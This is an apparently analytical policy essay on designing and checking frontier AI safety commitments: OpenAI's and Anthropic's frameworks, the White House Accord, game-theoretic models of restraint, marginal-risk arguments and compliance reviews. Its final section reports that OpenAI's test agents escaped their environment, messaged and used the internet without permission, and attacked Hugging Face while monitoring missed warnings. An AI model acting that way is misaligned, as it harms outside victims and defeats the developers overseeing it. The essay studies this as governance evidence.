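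A designer could replace "many" with a number, such as five of ten systems that an outside body selects, and list the classes of flaw that count. The framework also needs a trigger for incidents, because OpenAI's advisory group currently has discretion over when to order deeper tests of a model that may be near Critical. A stricter clause could require a written decision within ten days of any unauthorised intrusion, with a finding on each element of the definition. Work on the model would pause until the decision was made. OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the week before 25 July, so its decision would have been due by early August.

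The partial pause in work on Astra showed that the required action was unclear too. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. A better clause would list which of these activities "halt further development" covers.

The February argument came up again when Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were. The models in the attack had reportedly operated by themselves for days, which seemed to meet OpenAI's own condition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI disclosed in August that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This trigger is easier to check because it names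 a reference model, although "as capable" still needs a measure.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The signatories promised four layers of control, but the text had no deadlines and left standards to later meetings. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports criticism of the accord's vague language and notes that companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

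On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates for some of the work, as CNA reports.

| Layer | Promise in September | Date agreed in December | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | "Robust" monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment, and controls against hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What the standards must contain |
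| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December | Whether it can stop a release |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December | What the auditor may see and who receives the full findings |
| Board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports and make sure that problems are fixed | "Aim to" meet by 31 January to review compliance | How quickly the company must fix a problem |

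An outsider can now check whether each company has hired an auditor by the end of the year, but the quality of the audit is harder to check. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the auditor's task as assessing whether controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what each control is intended to do, so a weak control can pass if it works as designed. An auditor needs an outside standard to report that the design is inadequate.

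The order of the deadlines also makes compliance harder to check. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit against, and its board committee may review compliance on the day those standards are due. The committee may then be able to confirm little more than that a team, an auditor and a document exist. A better sequence would give the auditor a few months to test the controls against finished standards before the committee meets. The committee's review date is also the least binding, because a company that misses it can say that it aimed to meet it.

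### Whether the company can follow the text

A clear commitment can still fail if nobody inside the company has the time, skill or authority to carry it out. The grading rubric by Alaga and colleagues has three criteria for judging whether a company will adhere to its framework. Graders score the framework on each criterion from A (fully satisfies it) to F (completely fails to).

Graders assess feasibility, or how hard the commitments are to meet, by asking whether the necessary science exists or will exist in time, whether others have done the same thing, and whether the company has enough skilled staff, money and time. Asking these questions would have revealed the problem with GPT-5.3-Codex early, because OpenAI's exemption depended on a capability it had no reliable way to test.

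In the rubric, compliance is the likelihood that staff will do what the framework requires even when it is inconvenient. Its four indicators are clear responsibility for each task, incentives to carry it out, monitoring of whether staff do so, and oversight, preferably by people who don't do the work themselves. Incentives can include recognition for staff who comply and disciplinary or financial consequences for those who don't. Basing a manager's bonus only on the release date would count against the company on this indicator.

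Empowerment covers whether the people who implement the framework have the resources they need and are protected from interference, for instance by a product team. OpenAI's framework assigns responsibilities clearly, but gives the company's safety advisory group limited independence. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. The board can reverse those decisions, but this helps only if it learns about them in time.

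Alaga and colleagues suggest applying the rubric through expert surveys, repeated rounds of grading with discussion in between, or audits. Audits suit the adherence criteria best, because outsiders rarely know how a company pays its managers or staffs its safety team. The grades are still judgments, and the rubric does not weight the criteria. A designer shouldn't let a high mark for clear responsibilities hide a failing mark for resources, since a weakness in either alone can defeat a commitment.

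### Precise rules and broad standards

The remedies so far mostly make commitments more precise. A precise rule, such as "do not release a model that scores above 50 percent on this test", is easy to check but can miss dangers that nobody foresaw. A broad standard, such as "keep the risk acceptable", covers those dangers but leaves more to judgment.

Gallagher reports that in August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. The conflict was obvious because the promise included a number. xAI would not have had this excuse if it had also specified which models the rule covered.

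xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent. This may reflect real progress or only enough work to pass, and the score alone can't show which. It may not even show that the model is below the threshold. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance can easily shift a score near 50 percent by three points in either direction. A designer can deal with this by requiring the score plus its margin of error to stay below the limit, and by using fresh questions that the developer hasn't seen.

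Google's framework has a broader trigger, requiring new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 percent on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first said that the earlier ones applied, and later that it had carried out additional ones. A rule requiring new evaluations after any gain of 20 points on that benchmark would clearly have applied to this update. But the rule would already be out of date, because a model at 84.6 percent can gain at most 15.4 points.

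Precise triggers also put pressure on the people who assess the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a different finding could have forced a slowdown while competitors carried on. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The pressure is strongest when crossing a single numerical threshold would turn normal business into a complete halt. A designer can reduce it by adding intermediate steps and an outside decision-maker.

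The policy analyst Dean Ball defends laws that leave the details open because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but objects to companies writing the standards that bind them. She points to American accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. A similar body for AI could update a test within months if it had enough experts independent of the developers.

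Some of the seven parts of a commitment go out of date faster than others. Test scores and technical safeguards may be obsolete within a year, while a ten-day deadline, a named decision-maker or a duty to keep logs can work for much longer. A designer can therefore set out the procedure precisely in the main text and put the technical thresholds in an annex that expires every six months unless an outside body renews it. If the annex lapses, the strictest previous threshold should continue to apply, so that the developer never benefits from delay. The main text should also contain a broad duty to keep the risk acceptable, and state that passing the tests in the annex is not enough if the developer has other evidence of danger.

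## Providing for competitors that do not comply

A developer can fully comply with a precise commitment without making the world safer, because its rivals may have made no commitments or may break the ones they made. A framework's designer can provide for such rivals in four ways.

| Type of commitment | What the developer does if rivals don't restrain themselves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Keeps to its rule | Its users move to careless rivals, or it drops the rule once the cost becomes clear |
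| Right to relax | May lower its safeguards | It relaxes too readily, on evidence nobody else can check |
| Conditional on others | Owes nothing until enough of them join | Everyone waits, or one holdout releases all the rest |
| Minimum alone, more if others follow | Keeps to the minimum | The minimum becomes the normal standard |

An unconditional commitment is the easiest to check, because nobody has to find out what rivals are doing. A conditional commitment needs more detail than developers have so far given. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company did not say how many others would have to pause or what would count as verification.

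### The assurance game

Suppose two developers each choose between restraint and racing, without knowing what the other will do.

| Payoffs (first developer, second developer) | Second restrains | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| First restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each developer would restrain itself if it were sure the other would too. Joint restraint is stable because a developer that breaks away gets 3 instead of 4, but a joint race is also stable because a developer that stops alone gets 0 instead of 2.

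If the rival restrains itself with probability *q*, the average payoff is 4*q* for restraint and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, for racing. Restraint is worthwhile only if *q* is at least two thirds. If each developer thinks the other is 60 percent likely to restrain itself, restraint yields 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a harsher game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing has a higher payoff whatever the rival does. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if racing against a restrained rival yields 5 instead of 3. Trusting the rival then gives a company no reason to hold back, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty of more than 1 for racing. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's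 framework, thinks the prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit either, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Such a company may not want joint restraint on any terms.

### Verification and minimum participation

Where developers do want joint restraint, verification can raise *q*. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that its rival is holding back at 50 percent, and inspectors then examine the rival. The inspectors clear 95 percent of developers that hold back and wrongly clear 20 percent of those that race. A clean report raises the developer's estimate to 83 percent, well above two thirds. If the developer starts at 20 percent, the same report raises its estimate only to 54 percent. For that estimate to reach two thirds, the inspectors could wrongly clear no more than about 12 percent of racing developers, so inspections have to be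 more accurate where trust is lower.

Early detection also lowers the threshold. Suppose payoffs build up evenly over time, and inspectors always expose a racing developer halfway through, after which its rival starts racing too. The restrained developer now gets 1 instead of 0, and the one that raced first gets 2.5 instead of 3. If *q* is the chance that the rival restrains itself, the expected payoff is 1 + 3*q* for restraint and 2 + 0.5*q* for racing, so restraint has the higher payoff when *q* is above 40 percent.

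A minimum-participation clause brings a commitment into force only when enough parties have signed. Suppose the rival has a 60 percent chance of signing, signatories keep their commitments 90 percent of the time, and a company that refuses to sign always races. Without the clause, the chance that the rival restrains itself is 54 percent, which is too low. With the clause, the developer restrains itself only after the rival has signed, when the chance is 90 percent. If the rival refuses to sign, both race and the developer gets 2, instead of the 0 it would have got from unconditional restraint.

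The clause doesn't protect against a company that signs while intending to race. Such a company gains by signing, because its payoff is 3 when it races against a restrained rival and 2 in an open race. The parties therefore also need verification.

With more than two developers, the designer has to choose how many must join before the agreement takes effect. If five developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of joining, all five join only 33 percent of the time, but at least four join 74 percent of the time. A lower threshold makes agreement more likely but lets one developer stay out and take the others' users. A threshold based on shares of use or computing capacity is usually better than one based on the number of companies, because four small signatories would not make up for one large developer that stayed out. The agreement also needs a common starting date, or each party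 may wait for another to go first.

Competition law is another obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from cooperating on safety even when the benefit is demonstrable. According to Lawfare, the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Fortune (2026) reports that signatories of a July 2026 open letter, including OpenAI researchers, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. Their request suggests that companies can't easily write a participation clause by themselves.

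### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic has moved between these designs in successive versions of its safety framework. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause even if competitors did not.

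Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy had always contained an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The much broader exception in the October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then also have had to press the US government for regulation.

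Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It divided the old commitments into those it would keep whatever its rivals did and those it only recommends to the industry.

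| Capability threshold | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends to every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests | Argue strongly that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
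| Helping expert teams to make novel ones | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument to a higher standard, probably with security that stops state-level thieves |
| Opportunities for a model to commit high-stakes sabotage | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | Argue strongly that the model will not make a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
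| Automating research in key fields, including AI | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, assess alignment and publish reviewed reports | Argue strongly that the model is safe from states, malicious insiders and its own dangerous goals |

The middle column mostly lists activities, and the right-hand column lists results. Once a model can automate AI research, Anthropic could carry out every listed activity and still be unable to argue that the model was safe. Anthropic would then have to delay only if a separate clause about competitors required a delay.

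There are three such clauses, in an appendix:

- **Anthropic leads.** If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
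- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it for the same effort or less, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these clauses requires Anthropic to delay when several developers are similarly advanced and one of them is careless, the situation that prompted the rewrite. The clause on careful competitors works like a minimum-participation rule set at 100 percent, so a single careless company releases Anthropic from the commitment to delay. The threshold for a "highly capable" model is also high. In version 3.0, a model met it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

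Anthropic's old policy started with strict safeguards and required a reason to lower them, so uncertainty about competitors kept them strict. As Williams and Freund explain, the new policy starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead, so uncertainty now tends to leave them weaker. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether a clause applies. It promises to use its best judgment in those cases, which outsiders can't check.

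### Risk Reports, Roadmaps and later versions

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its public models and on internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The report must explain the dangers, the evidence, the safeguards and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it. If the case for accepting that risk depends largely on competitors' actions, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must also approve the report.

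External review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers then see almost everything and publish their criticisms. For other reports, Anthropic promised only to work towards regular outside review.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. Anthropic grades its progress publicly and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't meet it. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that could match everything its bug bounty participants could find. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal had a date and a measurable comparison, which is more than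 many binding commitments have, but Anthropic set the test and judged the result.

Four revisions followed within five months, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records them.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2026 | States that Anthropic may pause even where no clause requires it |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
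| 3.3, May 2026 | Narrows the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Redefines automated research, and requires full Risk Reports to go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance |

The competitor clauses kept their three triggers. Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that wording is too vague for a reviewer to show a breach. The Trust's new powers matter more, because they let a body other than the company's management start a review.

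### Arguments about the change

Karnofsky wanted such policies to make companies build safeguards in time and to give regulators tested practices to adopt; he never saw a unilateral pause as their main purpose. He thought a goal would achieve this only if staff believed they could reach it. The next level of Anthropic's old policy implied protection against state-backed thieves, perhaps within two years. He saw no way for the company to do that without something close to a pause, possibly for years. The prospect of a pause also put pressure on staff to find that models were harmless.

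Karnofsky also doubted that stopping would alarm anyone into action. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on such uncertain evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding.

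Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly and offered something else. They preferred the last option, partly because using the exception would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding.

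They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risk. A pause would have been a credible warning, and a report that finds the risk unacceptable but defends the release won't have the same effect. They also list promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. Neither would have slowed the company much, so competition does not explain why Anthropic left them out.

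Williams and Freund feared that other companies would copy Anthropic's retreat but not its new reports. The Future of Life Institute found weaker pause pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which is consistent with that prediction but doesn't show that Anthropic's decision caused them.

Other critics don't trust the company to judge its own case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race while it called for restraint. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, values the Risk Reports, which often contain embarrassing facts, but doubts that any rule could stop an unwilling company from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own policy. Karnofsky answers that outsiders can compare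 companies' reports and shame the worst. This works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, which are probably not the ones the collective action problem is about.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has produced a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

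Google DeepMind's looser text recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's highest threshold covered a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, so if a rival had an equivalent model, Meta's might fall below the threshold without anyone invoking an exception. Google DeepMind has since updated its framework, and OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026.

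OpenAI's clause gives outsiders the most to check of the three, because the company has to announce that it is using the clause. Under Meta's wording, a relaxation would look like an ordinary test result.

### The argument from marginal risk

These clauses depend on reasoning about marginal risk, which is the total risk with a model minus the total risk without it. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, releasing a second one may add little risk. Withholding it would then cost its developer money without protecting anyone.

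The argument that a second release adds little risk is much weaker when the rival's model has safeguards. Suppose those safeguards stop 90 percent of attackers, and a second developer releases an equally capable model with equally good safeguards. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, an attacker who tries both models has a 19 percent chance (1 − 0.9²) of succeeding. The second release adds 9 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success, almost as much as the 10 points added by the first.

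| Models available | Attackers who succeed | Added by the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 points |
| 2 | 19% | 9 points |
| 3 | 27% | 8 points |
| 5 | 41% | 7 points |
| 10 | 65% | 4 points |

Each developer can truthfully claim that it adds less risk than the one before, while the total rises from 10 to 65 percent. In the extreme case, two developers offer identical models with no safeguards. Each can argue that its model's marginal risk is zero because withdrawing that model alone would change nothing, yet withdrawing both would remove the danger. A designer should therefore require developers to estimate what would happen if everyone who relies on this argument withheld their models.

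Marginal-risk reasoning can also lower standards step by step. Suppose two developers may each create up to 10 percent more risk than the other because that difference is considered negligible. If they take turns using the allowance, each citing the other's last release, the permitted risk reaches 2.6 times the original level after ten steps.

OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than its rival prevents this spiral between two developers, because they can't each be more protective than the other. But it doesn't stop them from both lowering their safeguards toward those of a third developer that has no such rule. Suppose three developers block 90, 80 and 50 percent of attacks. The first two could each drop to 51 percent and still be more protective than the third. The average would fall from 73 to 51 percent, even though the third developer had changed nothing. OpenAI's other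 condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully rise, ought to rule this out, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

Anthropic's policy at least requires the company to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its marginal contribution is small. Under the policy, marginal analysis takes into account the risks "unavoidably" posed by other systems. That word should restrict the analysis more than it does. The risk from a rival's model is unavoidable if the model's weights are already public, but not if the rival released the model, or keeps it available, only because of Anthropic's example.

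### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, seven months after Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry had to slow down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps.

| Step | Who has to act | Anthropic's commitment |
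|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees | Each company | Unconditional |
| Agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democracies, with government help | Depends on others |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows | Governments | Depends on others |

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, the embedded evaluators. This is a sensible first step in an assurance game, since Amodei regards the evaluators as essential for verifying any later promise to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on the day the essay appeared, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), although thezvi thinks that neither company has given evaluators quite the access it promised. A developer can take this step before its competitors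 do because admitting evaluators means losing some secrecy but not stopping work. The other two steps limit progress, and Amodei did not offer to take them alone.

Amodei went somewhat further at the end of November. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on future models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and will extend the delay if its safety work has not progressed enough. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, and quotes Amodei calling the delays costly.

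Anthropic was willing to restrain itself alone for a short time, without requiring rivals to do anything first. Sacrifices of this kind can raise *q* more than an essay does, because a company that meant to race would be less willing to make them. This delay is limited evidence, however, because Anthropic decides when it ends and spent the extra weeks on staffing and on protecting its model weights, which also benefits the company.

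In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants legislation that sets speed limits for everyone. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise doesn't depend on competitors, but it has no test, deadline or decision-maker. As thezvi objects, Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out that nobody could build AI safely.

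### Conditions for a relaxation clause

A framework that lets developers relax their safeguards should require public evidence first. The developer should name the rival model, show that people can already obtain it, and publish tests comparing the two models' dangerous capabilities and safeguards. A forecast that a rival will soon reach the threshold, which was enough under Anthropic's 2024 exception, should not be enough, because two developers could each relax in anticipation of the other. If publishing a test would help attackers, an independent evaluator can review the details and publish its conclusion. The developer should also publish its estimate of total risk, including what the total would be if every developer using the same argument kept its safeguards.

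The clause also names the person or body that decides. A chief executive who wants to release the model is a poor choice. Approval by the board and the Trust, as in Anthropic's policy, is better, but both have duties to the company. An outside body could have ten working days to confirm the evidence, and the stricter safeguards would stay in force until it did.

The floor consists of safeguards that the developer keeps whatever its rivals do, such as Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. It has to be absolute, because a promise to remain better than the worst rival requires less as that rival gets worse. In the example of the three developers, a floor of 80 percent would let the most careful one drop from 90 to 80, but not to 51.

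Finally, each relaxation needs to expire after a set period, such as 90 days, or sooner if the rival withdraws its model or improves its safeguards. The developer can renew it only with new evidence. That evidence can't include a rival's decision to lower its own standards in response to the relaxation, or two developers could use each other's exceptions to renew their own indefinitely.

The same conditions have to apply to amendments. Anthropic never had to satisfy the terms of its old exception, because it rewrote the policy before it needed the exception. If a company can still rewrite its policy this way, a designer should assume that it will do so whenever that is easier than satisfying the clause.

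## Checking what developers do

Conditions for relaxing safeguards restrain a developer only if someone else can find out what it did. For each commitment, the framework's designer therefore works out what evidence a breach would leave and who would have it.

| Commitment | Evidence that could reveal a breach | What this evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework or report by a certain date | The published document | Whether staff follow it |
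| Test each model before using it | Dated test records, and a repeat of some tests | Unwelcome results that nobody recorded |
| Restrict access to model weights | Access logs | Copies made outside the logged systems |
| Let safety staff block a release | Staff interviews, board minutes and internal messages | Objections that staff were afraid to raise |
| Pause work after a serious alert | Alert logs, and an inside observer who watches a drill | Work that no monitor covers |
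| Stop training a model | Measurements of computing and electricity use | Training on chips the developer didn't declare |

A developer that has stopped training still uses its chips to serve customers, so a reviewer has to compare its measured computing use with records of what the computing was for. If meters record 100 units of computing in a month, and the records account for 85 as customer use and permitted research, the developer has to explain the other 15. A reviewer could check Anthropic's delay in training its next model this way, provided the list of its data centres was complete.

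### Tests of models and checks on conduct

Testing a model measures what it can do, but doesn't establish whether its developer kept its promises. Suppose a developer promises to test every model before employees use it, but runs the tests three months late and finds the model harmless. An evaluator who repeats the tests will also find it harmless, and will have to check the dates in the developer's records to discover the breach. Conversely, a developer can follow its testing procedure exactly and still miss a dangerous capability because the procedure is poor.

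Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from audits of AI systems. A compliance reviewer may still test a model, for instance to check results the company reported.

### How a compliance review works

The 2025 proposal by Homewood and colleagues concerns voluntary compliance reviews, which Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning. No type of firm has all the skills a reviewer needs. Evaluation organisations such as METR know frontier models well but had never carried out a compliance review. The four big accounting firms have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but know little about frontier AI. They can hire AI specialists, but this complicates the contracts and makes it less clear who answers for a mistake. Law firms are good at interviewing witnesses. Legal privilege may protect what they find, which could make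 staff more open but also keep the findings from the public.

The reviewer then needs evidence, which the proposal sorts into four tiers:

- Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, records how the company intends to govern itself.
- Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, records how it puts those intentions into practice.
- Operational evidence comes from close to the work, through staff interviews, meetings and walkthroughs in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish.
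- Technical evidence includes test results, system logs and the monitoring systems themselves.

Access to more tiers gives the reviewer more confidence in the findings but exposes more of the company's secrets.

To judge compliance, the reviewer can grade the framework's commitments as written. This takes little effort, but leaves vague commitments open to interpretation. A more exact method is to break each commitment into controls, specific measures that the company either has or lacks. One example in the proposal is a commitment to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release. Its controls include two named employees who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and notes any deviations. Reviewers could also grade how mature each process is, but Homewood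 and colleagues think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

The company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls before the review, so it may choose ones it already satisfies. If a control only requires a meeting after every release, the company can satisfy it without anyone checking the safety case. The reviewer should therefore also list the commitments that have no control or only a weak one.

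Different people can receive the findings in different detail. The board and senior managers would generally get a detailed report, and employees could read a lightly redacted one under a confidentiality agreement. The public might get nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the planned remedies. In the nuclear industry, the World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps its reviews confidential, though a plant can announce that it had one. Such an announcement is poor evidence of compliance, because the plant can make it regardless of what the reviewers found. If a developer publishes a summary, the reviewer should write it so that the developer can't leave out unfavorable findings.

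A company found not to be complying can continue development, delay certain steps until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. It would define the key areas and the steps in advance. But Homewood and colleagues also suggest that the company could act only on findings it agrees with, which would let it avoid a delay by disputing a finding. A stricter rule would keep the delay in force until the reviewer confirms that the company has fixed the problem or an independent arbiter overturns the finding.

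Reviews can happen on a schedule, in response to a trigger such as a planned release, or when it suits the company. Staff may behave better around the time of a review, which is a drawback if it comes at a quiet time of year but an advantage if it comes just before a release.

The proposal combines these choices into three versions, which companies can mix.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
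|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big accounting firm | Accounting firm and evaluation firm | Accounting firm and several specialists |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural, procedural and staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Framework as written | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| Public disclosure | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
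| Delay after a bad finding | None | Until compliant in a few key areas | Until compliant in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either of the less demanding versions as a first review. But the minimalist version would probably detect few breaches, because organisation charts and minutes contain little about what staff do each day.

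### Costs and objections

A review involves fees and takes up the time of managers, lawyers and engineers. Some of these demands are the same for any company, so they are harder for small developers to meet. Developers can reduce them by doing an internal review first and having one staff member deal with the reviewers.

Security is a more serious objection, because a reviewer who learns how a company protects its models also learns where the protection is weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a faulty setting during a security compliance review and later used it to reach the bank Capital One's data. A developer can reduce this risk by recording every file a reviewer opens, keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room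 and dividing the work so that no reviewer sees everything. Reviewers may also find weaknesses the company missed, so a review can improve security overall.

Reviewers can't fix a vague commitment. They may have to report that they can't tell whether the company complied, which is more useful than a pass if the company then has to clarify the text. Research on other kinds of audits suggests that employees perform better when they expect one, but it's uncertain how much reviews would change the conduct of AI developers.

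### Detection in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their intended environment and attacked Hugging Face. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI had assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight during testing, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what its agents were doing.

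| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages, and agents using the internet, without permission | The leaders who handled the July security incident were unaware of the message exchange |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | Staff opened a security incident after agents caused an outage | OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing |
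| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and announced this on 21 July |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the decision of 27 June, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes the contact of 17 July.

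Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to detect the attack itself. It contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had worked out that the intruder was an autonomous agent but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

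The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI took at least a week to discover its part in it. Its staff had seen the first signs about eight weeks before that discovery. The alert that led to the discovery concerned OpenAI's own systems, which the agents had also attacked. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have taken longer.

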